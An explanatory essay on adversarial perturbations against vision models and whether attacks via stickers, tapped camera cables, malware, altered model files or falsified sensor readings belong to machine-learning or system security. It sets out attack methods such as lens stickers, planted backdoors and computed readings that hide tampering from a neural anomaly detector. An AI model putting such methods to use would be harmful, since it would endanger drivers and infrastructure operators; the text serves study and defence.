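# Adversarial perturbations and the boundary between machine-learning security and system security

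## Adversarial perturbations, machine-learning systems and the basic ideas of system security

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Researchers have studied these perturbations most closely in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The subject belongs to machine-learning security, which developed alongside the much older field of computer security, and specialists disagree about the boundary between the two. They disagree most about cases where an attacker delivers the perturbation by taking over part of the system around the model.

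Suppose a car that must brake for stop signs has a camera that sends pictures over a cable to a computer, where a detector, a model that finds and labels objects, picks out the signs. Stickers on a sign can make the detector miss it even though the camera, cable and computer all work as intended. The detector can also miss a clean sign if someone fits a small device to the cable that alters each picture on its way to the computer. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) demonstrates such an attack between a USB camera and an object detector. The manufacturer would probably give the sticker problem to the people who train detectors, and ask other engineers to find out how a stranger reached the wiring and why the computer accepted pictures without checking where they came from.

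### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Let f be the model, x an input that it labels correctly, and δ (delta) a change to that input. In the usual mathematical definition, δ is an adversarial perturbation if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) is wrong.

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is called the norm bound. The double bars denote a norm, which reduces a long list of changes to a single size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the attacker may use. Under the maximum norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a bound of 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 lets the attacker alter every pixel value by up to 16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) went no higher than 16 in most of the experiments in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* because people take such changes for slight noise, if they notice them at all.

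The bound is a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the maximum norm and leaves fuller measures of visual similarity to later research. A sticker exceeds a tight maximum-norm bound because it changes a small patch of the picture by a great deal, but researchers still call the stickered sign an adversarial example, their name for the altered input x + δ. So the bound is more a feature of particular experiments than of adversarial examples in general.

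Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first showed the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output it, keeping every pixel value within its valid range. The search succeeded for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, barely visible changes made an image classifier label every picture an ostrich. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a network right about half the time, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

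*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using only a weighted sum. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. With n values and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, each change raises the score by about 0.00004, and together they raise it by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by about 0.015, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

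Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though more complicated than weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method sets δ = ε × sign(gradient), where the gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the model's error. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is; one recent paper is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

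To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker needs the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call an attack with this knowledge white-box, and an attack by someone who can at most submit inputs and observe outputs black-box. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, and Papernot (2018) describes the usual way around it in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. The attacker queries the hidden model, trains a substitute on its outputs, and finds perturbations that fool the substitute. These often fool the hidden model too, because different models share many of their errors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial cars are harder to fool in this way than research models.

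The attacks described so far tailor δ to one picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever an image kept its original label, they added the smallest further change that would alter the label, then trimmed the total to fit the norm bound, which let no pixel value move by more than 10. The result changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of images not used in the calculation, depending on the network. Universal perturbations suit attacks on video feeds because a device on a cable can add the same pattern to every frame without computing anything during the attack. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applies the idea to physical objects, with stickers that go in the same place on every street sign.

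The best-known defence is adversarial training, which puts perturbed inputs into the training data with their correct labels. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error under their own attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues then wrote the aim as a single formula:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), S for the set of changes open to the attacker and E for the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst change in S for a given picture. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss under these worst changes low. In 2017, under the strongest attacks tried, the method gave over 89 per cent accuracy on digits and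 46 per cent on a harder set of small colour photographs. A model whose output stays correct under every change in S is robust with respect to S. The formula gives no guarantee about changes outside S, such as a large sticker when S contains only faint noise.

### From the scene to the action

A detector cannot stop a car by itself. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set out the path that data takes through any system built on machine learning, and for the car it runs roughly like this:

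scene → sensor → preprocessing → model → post-processing → action

Light from the sign enters the lens, and the sensor turns it into numbers. Preprocessing crops the picture and scales it to the size the model accepts. The model returns labels and positions, usually with a confidence score for each. Post-processing may then discard weak detections or compare several frames. In the commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested, it commonly kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed the sign. Then the controller brakes, or the dashboard shows the driver a symbol.

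A machine-learning system consists of a model, the sensors, code and hardware around it, and the people and actions that depend on it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, insist on distinguishing the system from the model because so much research concerns the model alone. They point out that some inputs never reach a model. For example, a system that watches a company network for intruders may use fixed rules to handle traffic that matches a known attack and send only the rest to the model.

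The connections between the stages of a machine-learning system matter as much as the stages themselves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) covers an attacker between the camera and the preprocessing who corrupts or replaces the frames, and one between the post-processing and the controller who overwrites the steering command. The second attacker does not need to fool the model, which may have labelled everything correctly.

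According to Kurakin and colleagues, every study of adversarial examples for neural networks until 2016 had assumed that the attacker could feed numbers directly into the model, bypassing the camera or other sensor. They printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. This made attacks using physical stickers a serious possibility. The original assumption was odd for any system with a camera, since an outsider who can set exact pixel values inside a car already has access to the cable or the computer.

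### Ideas from system security

Much of the vocabulary of system security goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. University courses still use it; Levchenko (2017), for example, presented its principles to students in *CSE 127*. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and they hoped to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

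Any claim of security depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Disk encryption protects the files on a laptop from a thief who takes it while it is switched off, but not from someone who has watched the owner type the password. Calling the laptop "secure" therefore means very little unless one says which attacker one has in mind. In machine learning, the norm bound is part of the threat model. It describes an attacker who can change the input by at most ε, but does not specify how the attacker gained that ability.

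A trust boundary is the line across which data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. An online shop has one between the customer's browser and its server. A customer can edit anything the browser sends, including the price of a coat, so a well-designed server ignores the price in the order and looks it up in its own records. For the car, the lens is a natural trust boundary, because anyone can put things in front of it. The designer decides whether to draw another boundary at the cable.

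The trusted computing base lies behind the boundary and consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware. On a phone with a PIN, it includes the chip that checks the PIN and the core of the operating system. It should not include a weather app, and if a bug in that app can unlock the phone, the trusted computing base is larger than the designers intended. Papernot applies the idea directly to machine learning, saying that a model can be only as secure as the computer that hosts it.

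Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles concern access. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. A photo editor, for example, should have access to photos but not to the microphone, so that someone who hijacks the editor cannot use the microphone. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Suppose a company removes a former employee from a shared document. If the server checked permissions only when that person first opened the file, they could keep using it in an old browser tab. Checking permissions on every request would prevent this.

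Complete mediation also requires reliably identifying the source of each request, which is hard to do with machine learning. Papernot notes that public models often answer queries from people who have given little or no identification, which makes it hard to block hostile users. The problem is worse for a camera reading road signs, because it has to accept light from anywhere.

The work factor is the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone who types guesses at a keyboard, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. They warned that the work factor is rarely this easy to calculate, because most break-ins exploit a mistake in the design or the code, and nobody can predict how long an attacker will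 take to find one.

### Two communities and their habits

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers that many people used at once, where one user might write a program to get at another's files. By then, testers had attacked many general-purpose systems and obtained protected information from all of them. This experience led to the habit of presuming that any component may be faulty or controlled by an attacker, and enforcing rules on what it can reach.

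Nearly all machine-learning algorithms, by contrast, assume that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble its training data, as Papernot explains. He gives the example of a model that sorts insurance applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes or low risk. Given the file of someone who is short-sighted, the model must still return one of the three answers, because it has no way to reject the file. Researchers were studying attacks on learned classifiers by 2004, according to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020). The work on deep networks began with Szegedy and colleagues, and it adopted the methods of machine learning, where researchers measure progress on shared test sets. Its standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within the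 norm bound.

Robust accuracy takes the worst δ for each picture and then averages over the pictures. A model that scores 90 per cent fails on one test picture in ten, and an attacker who can choose the picture will look for one of those. Papernot complains more generally that machine-learning researchers have measured expected performance, while security requires guarantees against the attacker's best option. Evtimov and colleagues, who studied deployed products with full access to their code and models, object that the score also fixes the attacker's abilities in advance, and they would treat the whole matter as a systems question.

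The two communities have never been clearly separate. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues described work scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with little shared vocabulary. Apruzzese and colleagues later counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. The communities still approach problems differently, as the example of the car's cable shows. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on how δ arrived, so a given pattern of pixels counts the same whether it came through the lens or from a device on the cable. An engineer who secures the cable might have the camera attach a cryptographic signature to each picture, so that the computer can reject any picture altered in transit. That check works equally well against faint noise and a complete substitute film, but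 not against stickers, which change the scene before the camera records it.

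## Control of the input and control of the system

An attacker has input control if they can influence what a machine-learning system receives, but only through channels open to outsiders, such as a road sign, an uploaded file or a web page. An attacker has system control if they can read or change something inside the system that outsiders should not reach, such as a cable, the memory, the code or the output. The distinction depends on what the system's design allows an outsider to influence, not on pixels.

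Anyone with an account on a website that sorts holiday photographs can upload a file and choose every pixel value in it. An attacker who adds a faint δ to a photograph before uploading it therefore needs only input control, even though the change is digital and exact. Delivering the same δ to the car's detector with the same precision takes system control because the carmaker, unlike the website's owner, did not invite strangers to supply pixel values. This is true even if the two models receive identical numbers. Someone who taps the cable only to copy the frames also has system control, without changing any pixels.

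A person can have authority in this sense without legal permission. Putting stickers on a stop sign is usually an offence, but the camera records the sign whether or not someone has tampered with it. Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, listed who manages each source of data for such a system and noted that the roadside may have no manager. They also counted developers and operators among the possible attackers. A technician who swaps the model file during a service has control of the system without breaking in.

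Attacks through open channels worry penetration testers. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that an attacker can change a system's behaviour through an image, a document or a sensor reading without crossing any authorisation boundary. A tester who looks only for stolen passwords and hijacked servers will miss such attacks.

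Authority matters less in other classifications. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists six capabilities an attacker might have. One is "testing data control", the ability to add perturbations to inputs once the model is in use. The uploaded photograph, the stickered sign and the device on the cable all involve this capability, because its definition does not specify how the attacker gained it. NIST leaves attacks on the computing platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so an engineer looking up the cable attack would need two taxonomies, one for the perturbation and one for the tampering.

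Many attacks use both kinds of control at different steps. Kawamoto and colleagues call a conventional intrusion that prepares an attack on the model a "pre-attack". An example is stealing the model's parameters to compute perturbations exactly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, describes a similar case in its *AI Security Overview*, in which an attacker steals a model from the developers' computers, experiments on the copy, and then presents the finished input to the real system. If that input is a sticker, the attacker needed control of the system to design it but only control of the input to use it.

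### Five places to attack, and a method

*Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) follows the data through a deployed system and identifies five points where an attacker could intervene.

The first place an attacker might alter the input is the physical scene, for example by changing a stop sign. Gupta and Dasgupta expected only large changes to work there, because conditions such as lighting tend to obscure faint noise. They cited experiments in which printing an adversarial image made it much less effective, and sometimes completely ineffective. However, many of the images that Kurakin and colleagues printed still fooled a classifier, which suggests that smaller changes can sometimes work too.

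An attacker might also tamper with the sensor or other input and output devices, for example by modifying a sensor to add noise as it turns light into numbers, or by putting a patterned sticker on a camera lens.

Faint perturbations added on the communication channel between the sensor and the model survive because weather and optics cannot spoil them there. Gupta and Dasgupta conceded that an intruder with full control of the channel could simply change the picture or the output, but they still considered the case because some intruders may manage only slight changes. They said much the same of the host computer, and added that an intruder there could probably disable any defence running on it.

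The last point is the model before deployment, when someone can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that appears only for particular inputs. Gupta and Dasgupta considered this the most worrying of the five because finding a backdoor may take extensive and regular testing.

They discussed the adaptive attacker separately because it is defined by its method rather than by a fixed position on the map. This attacker sends test inputs and uses the model's answers to find its decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the label. On a public service, the attacker needs only control of the input to do this.

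An attack on the scene requires control of the input, while attacks on the channel or the host normally require control of the system. So does altering the model before deployment, though the attacker acts before the finished system exists. The sensor is harder to classify, as the lens sticker will show. The location of an attack does not by itself determine which kind of control it requires. Papernot and colleagues compared two attackers of a network intrusion detector, an insider who can consult the model and an eavesdropper who sees only the traffic. Both face the same system with the same points of attack, but the insider can read something that outsiders should not.

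Gupta and Dasgupta then matched each point with a defence and the people who should provide it:

| Attack point | Defence | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the input | Preprocessing | System and software developers |
| Sensor and input/output devices | Testing and reliability work | Operations teams for software and AI (DevOps, AIOps, MLOps) |
| Communication channel | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security |
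| Host operating system | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security |
| Model structure | Formal methods (mathematical proofs about behaviour) | Data and machine-learning scientists |
| Adaptive attack | Dynamic and active learning | Data and machine-learning scientists, network staff |

The rows for the channel and the host are uncontroversial. The row for changed inputs is doubtful, because it assigns the most studied problem in machine-learning security to software developers and offers them only preprocessing, such as a filter that smooths out noise. The table omits adversarial training. Gupta and Dasgupta assigned it to data scientists elsewhere in the paper, but thought it impractical to retrain every deployed model whenever a new attack appeared. Yet they also complained that preprocessing is static and does not keep up with new attacks. A filter has to remove the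 perturbation and leave the sign readable, and someone has to test it against attackers who know how it works. A software developer can install such a filter, but designing it is a machine-learning problem. OWASP accordingly assigns the filtering of suspicious inputs to data and model engineers.

Google's *Risks*, a list that accompanies its Secure AI Framework, divides responsibility between organisations instead of professions. It uses the standard example of evasion, stickers on a stop sign, and makes both the creator of the model and the company that builds a product with it responsible. This division seems closer to how a carmaker and its supplier would have to share the work. The control *Risks* lists for evasion is adversarial training and testing.

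The sensor row has a different fault. Gupta and Dasgupta called for knowledge of hardware, firmware and connected devices in their discussion, but named operations teams in the table. An operations team might notice a drop in detections, but someone else would have to inspect the camera.

In the model row, formal methods are an odd remedy for a file that someone altered between training and installation. A checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, would reveal the alteration with much less effort. Gupta and Dasgupta offered the table to start a discussion, and it is useful for that, but the doubtful rows show how hard it is to infer from the location of an attack which profession should handle it.

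### Three tests

There are at least three ways to decide whether an attack belongs to machine-learning security or to system security.

The access test classifies an attack by where the attacker's access comes from. An attack through an open channel belongs to machine-learning security, and an attack that depends on reaching something closed belongs to system security. OWASP's main table of threats is organized roughly this way, with separate entries for using the model, breaking into the deployed model, the engineering environment and the supply chain.

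The flaw test classifies an attack by the weakness it exploits. Kawamoto and colleagues define machine-learning-specific security as protection against "risks arising via trained models". If a car misses a sign because an attacker exploited a buffer overrun, a bug that lets a program write past the memory set aside for it, they count the attack as conventional, even though the car's behaviour looks the same from outside as it would in an attack on the model. Roughly, the model is at fault if a careful person, given exactly the input that reached the model, would have answered correctly.

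The repair test classifies an attack by what would stop it. Better training points to machine-learning security, while a lock, a signature or a permission check points to system security. However, the repair can be outside the component that has the flaw. Kawamoto and colleagues noted that no known training method produces a model that behaves correctly on all adversarial examples, so they recommended controls elsewhere in the system, such as a program that restricts what reaches the model.

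The tests give mostly the same answer for the sticker on a sign. The attacker uses an open channel, and a driver looking at the same picture would still see a stop sign. According to Google's list, ordinary wear could cause the same mistake if the training pictures did not include worn signs, which is another reason to blame the model. Training is the obvious repair, but a carmaker could also compare detections with a map of known signs, so even here the repair need not come entirely from machine learning.

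### A sticker on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, moved the sticker from the object to the camera. They printed a few coloured dots on transparent film with an office laser printer and fixed the film over the lens. The sticker affected every picture the camera took, so it had to work as a universal perturbation, from many angles and distances. They aimed to make a classifier give every object of one kind a chosen wrong label, such as "mouse" for every computer keyboard. The attack was white-box, against ResNet-50, a standard network.

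The optics restrict such an attacker severely. A dot on the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a soft translucent blot, and fine patterns are impossible. Beyond a certain point, printing a smaller dot only makes the blot fainter. Li and colleagues described the effect of one dot on a pixel as a blend:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × dot colour

α = α_max × exp(−d^β), where d = (distance from the dot's centre)² / r²

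α is the opacity of the blot at that pixel. It equals α_max at the centre and falls towards zero further out, at a rate set by the radius r and the exponent β. With an opacity of 0.3, a black dot turns a pixel value of 200 into 140. This change of 60 far exceeds the bound of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues mostly kept to, although the result looks like dust on the lens.

To keep the attack realistic, Li and colleagues photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot and adjusted the formula until its output resembled the photograph with the dot, repeating this for 50 dots. They then fixed the radius, opacity and softness at the values they found, allowed only ten printable colours, and searched for the best arrangement. For each dot in turn, the search tried every colour at every position on a 45 by 45 grid and kept the most damaging choice, then used gradients to fine-tune the positions.

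They tested the patterns digitally before printing any. With six dots, the share of keyboard pictures that the classifier labelled correctly fell from 85 to 48 per cent, and it labelled 36 per cent of them as a mouse. When they dropped the requirement that the sticker be printable and inconspicuous, a pattern aimed at street signs fooled the classifier 83 per cent of the time, which gives some idea of how much those requirements weakened the attack.

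They tested real stickers in five 1,000-frame videos of a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in about 52 per cent of frames and the correct label in 27 per cent. The first figure is better evidence that the attack worked, because classifiers of this kind also fail on rotated or oddly cropped pictures, and any smudge might have lowered accuracy. A random smudge would be very unlikely to make the classifier label a street sign as a guitar pick in 605 of 1,000 frames.

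Later work extended the idea from classifiers to object detectors. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes a patch on the camera lens that hid about 42 per cent of stop signs from detectors, while the detectors still found nearly 80 per cent of other objects.

By the flaw test, these are attacks on the model, because a person looking through the stickered camera still recognises the keyboard. The result of the access test depends on the installation. Li and colleagues described the danger as arising "when an attacker can access a camera". A passer-by can touch the lens of a doorbell, but an attacker would have to get into a locked car to reach a camera behind its windscreen. Even the doorbell case is arguable, since the owner expects strangers to stand in front of the lens but not to stick things to it.

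The repair could come from either field. Engineers could add simulated dots to the training pictures, or someone could wipe the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) concedes that a routine check would expose a sticker, and instead proposes a small scratch on the lens or its cover, which can pass for ordinary wear. This weakens the case for inspection, because an inspector who finds a scratch has no particular reason to suspect an attack and may well leave the camera in service.

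### Malware and altered models

Suppose next that malware on the car's computer edits each frame before the detector receives it. This access is plainly an intrusion, but the result of the flaw test depends on the edit. If the malware adds faint noise, the attacker exploits both the security hole that let the malware in and the model's sensitivity to the noise. If the malware replaces the sign with background, a person would miss the sign too, and the model's output is correct for the image it received.

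Both cases need a system security fix. A robust model might withstand the faint noise, but the malware could then switch to painting out the sign. Cryptographically signing the frames might not help either, because the malware could edit a frame after the computer has checked its signature. The carmaker has to keep the malware out of the system, or at least away from the memory that holds the frames. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* also treats tampering with a live model's inputs and outputs as a system security problem, and prescribes conventional protection.

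The tests conflict most clearly over the altered model file. If someone plants a backdoor in the detector's file before the factory installs it, so that the detector ignores any stop sign with a yellow square on it, this is a system matter by the access test, because outsiders should not be able to write to that file. By the flaw test it is a machine-learning matter, because the wrong answer comes from the trained model, and Kawamoto and colleagues classify it as machine-learning-specific. The distinction they draw is narrow, because they treat faults induced in the hardware as conventional, and a memory fault can change the same parameters.

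The right repair depends on when the model was altered. If it was altered between the supplier and the factory, a checksum obtained from the supplier by a separate route will reveal the change. If a dishonest employee of the supplier altered it before the checksum was computed, the checksum will match and the factory will install the backdoor. Then only tests of the model's behaviour have much chance of finding the backdoor, and the testers would have to think of trying yellow squares. Retraining may not remove it, since Google's list includes backdoors built into a network's structure that can survive full retraining.

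| Attack | Access test | Flaw test | Repair test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Machine learning | Machine learning | Mainly machine learning | Yes |
| Sticker on a lens | Depends on the installation | Machine learning | Either | Partial |
| Malware adds faint noise | System | Both | System | Partial |
| Malware paints out the sign | System | System | System | Yes |
| Model file altered in transit | System | Machine learning | System | No |
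| Model file altered at the supplier | System | Machine learning | Mainly machine learning | No |

People mean different things when they ask which field an attack belongs to. An investigator wants to know how the attacker got in, a researcher wants to know whether the model misread something that a person would have read correctly, and a manager has to decide whom to pay for the repair. For the altered file, the answers could easily involve three different departments.

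Guides also limit their scope to keep the subject manageable. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) assumes that ordinary defences, such as protection against unauthorised network access, are already in place. It leaves out model theft through a standard vulnerability unless the attack also interferes with the AI-specific processes. That limit is reasonable for a guide, but it is not a finding about where such attacks belong. A company whose ordinary defences have holes cannot make the same assumption.

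Allahbakhsh and colleagues would define penetration by its outcome. In their definition, an attacker has penetrated a system if, under a stated threat model, they can feasibly make its learned behaviour defeat one of the system's purposes. The attack with the stickered sign then counts as a penetration if the car drives past the sign, even though the attacker never touched the car.

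## The argument that an attacker inside the system does not need perturbations

Malware that can edit camera frames inside a car's computer can add faint noise to them or simply paint out the stop sign, and it is hard to see why its author would bother with the noise. Researchers have made this point several times, usually in a sentence or two. In full, the redundancy argument has three premises and a conclusion:

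1. An attacker with system control can replace the model's input or its output outright.
2. Replacement achieves every goal that an adversarial perturbation would achieve, at no greater cost.
3. Attackers take the cheaper route.
4. Therefore a robust model buys nothing against an attacker with system control.

If the conclusion is true, attacks through cables and malware are a matter for system security alone, and a carmaker worried about them has no reason to pay for adversarial training. But if some intruders would do better with perturbations, a robust model is still useful after a break-in.

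### Where the argument comes from

Security engineers reasoned this way about computers long before researchers began perturbing images to fool classifiers. In 2000 Scott Culp published Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a list of problems that no software company can patch. According to one law, if an attacker can alter the operating system, "it's not your computer anymore". The operating system enforces the rules about who may do what on the machine, so an attacker who can change its files can already collect passwords, become an administrator or add new functions, and gains nothing from a further trick.

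In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026), Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by editing certain settings. Only an administrator can edit those settings, which exist so that administrators can set the policy. Chen compared the report to a complaint that a lock is insecure because the door opens from the inside. A report that an attacker with full control of a car's computer can add noise to the frames would probably get much the same answer.

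Microsoft's 2013 post of the same name describes a bug that the company promised to fix even though it did not count it as a vulnerability. A file with a particular name in a particular directory could make a computer unusable until someone restarted it, but only administrators could write to that directory. A carmaker could likewise treat a detector's sensitivity to noise as a defect worth repairing, even if it gives an attacker no new access.

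In machine learning, Evtimov and colleagues applied the argument to cloud services whose customers choose the pixels that a vision model receives. An attacker who can choose the pixels can "outright replace the image" with one unrelated to the real scene. Attackers without that control have to project fake objects or make physical ones, which takes much more equipment and expertise. Gupta and Dasgupta make the same argument in their concession about intruders on the channel or the host computer.

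Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* whether attackers of any kind would choose small perturbations. They examined the scenarios that papers on defences had cited as motivation. The most common was the altered stop sign, and they pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The detector makes no mistake, because the sign is no longer visible. They suggested that a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could use a clear spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, since it also prevents a person reviewing the pictures from reading the plate.

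Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. In many cases a less noticeable change would help the attacker but would not be necessary. Their argument therefore applies to much more than break-ins. It also allows for cases where making a change less noticeable is worth the effort, and most objections to the redundancy argument concern such cases.

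### When a robustness guarantee applies

Let x be the input that the model would receive if nobody interfered, and let D(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can deliver instead. A robustness guarantee of radius ε for the model f covers every input in the ball

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

By itself, the guarantee rules out every attack on this input only if

D(x) ⊆ B(x),

which means that everything the attacker can deliver lies within ε of the true input.

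A device that can only add weak interference to a camera signal, changing no pixel value by more than ε, satisfies this condition. A device that can rewrite whole frames does not, because its D(x) contains every picture of the right size. Better training cannot help against the second device. Let x₁ be a frame that shows a stop sign and x₂ the same stretch of road without one. If the attacker can deliver x₂ when the true frame is x₁, the model receives the same input in both situations and must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them.

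An attacker who can write the output makes the model irrelevant more directly. The controller acts on a value y, which is normally f(x). If the attacker sets y, f has no influence on what the car does.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how narrow a robustness guarantee can be. They attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which resists changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack kept each digit and the pixels close to it, but changed the rest of the background without limit. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

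Even when D(x) extends beyond the ball, a guarantee removes the attacker's options inside the ball. This is useful if the attacker would have preferred one of those options to replacement.

### Attackers who control only a part

Culp's law assumes that control of one protected part means control of the rest. Eight years later, Johansson defended that assumption in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* with the example of edlin, an ancient text editor that still came with Windows although almost nobody ran it. Altering edlin alone does no harm, but an attacker with the right to alter it could alter any other operating-system file too. Johansson also described exceptions, such as a browser mode designed to keep web code from changing the operating system. Microsoft's *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* softened another law from *10 Immutable Laws*, about running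 a stranger's program, to "not solely your computer anymore".

Partial control is common in cars and factories, which contain many separate computers and programs, but it doesn't automatically give the attacker a reason to use perturbations. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, consists of modules that send one another messages. In a simulation based on a recorded test drive, an attacker controls only the satellite positioning module, which also publishes coordinate data that other modules use to place obstacles on the road. The attacker adds 15 to one coordinate and subtracts 2 from another. The software mistakenly places the obstacles in the next lane, and the car hits them. The attacker has to send the false messages for five seconds, because another module keeps obstacles in memory for that long.

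An attacker who instead takes over the driver for Apollo's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, can make obstacles disappear even more easily, by setting the height of the lidar data to zero. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model or a search for a clever pattern. Both support the redundancy argument, since control of a single module was enough for crude falsification.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) directly compares crude and computed attacks on water distribution networks. In these networks, local controllers send sensor readings to a central computer. A neural network there, trained to reproduce normal readings, raises an alarm when the readings it receives differ too much from its reproduction. The attacker is already tampering with the water system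 and tries to hide this by falsifying the readings.

The crude method is replay, in which the attacker sends readings recorded earlier during normal operation. Erba and colleagues compared it with two ways of computing altered readings. An attacker who knows the detector searches for changes it won't flag, while one who doesn't know it trains a separate network to make suspicious readings look normal. The table gives the share of time steps under attack that the detector still flagged.

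| Network and sensors controlled | No concealment | Replay | Computed, detector known | Computed, detector unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all sensors | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Real, all sensors | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| Simulated, one controller's sensors | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| Real, one controller's sensors | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay did at least as well as either computed method, as the redundancy argument predicts. Replay also needed no calculation, while the search took 2.28 seconds per time step on the simulated network and 0.60 on the real one. But when the attacker controlled only one controller's sensors in the real network, replay achieved almost nothing, while the search cut detection to 12 per cent. Old readings from a few sensors clash with live readings from the others. For example, a tank may appear to be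 filling while the pump that feeds it reports no flow. Computed changes can avoid such clashes by keeping the altered readings consistent with the live ones.

The advantage is not universal, since all three methods did about equally well with one controller in the simulated network. But in another test on that network, where the attacker could choose which sensors to control, replay set off more alarms than no concealment until it covered 40 of the 43 readings. So the premise that replacement is always at least as good is false for some intruders with partial control.

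### Attackers who need the real input

Some attackers could replace the input, but doing so would defeat their purpose. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past a model that recognises copyrighted video. An unrelated video would pass easily, but his audience is paying to see the fight. Similarly, a spammer has to deliver an advertisement, and a malware writer needs a file that still runs.

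These cases contradict the claim that replacement serves every goal, but they do little to justify research on faint perturbations. Viewers of a pirated match will accept odd cropping or a large border, so the attacker can make many changes far larger than any small perturbation bound allows. The malware author can rewrite or encrypt most of the program.

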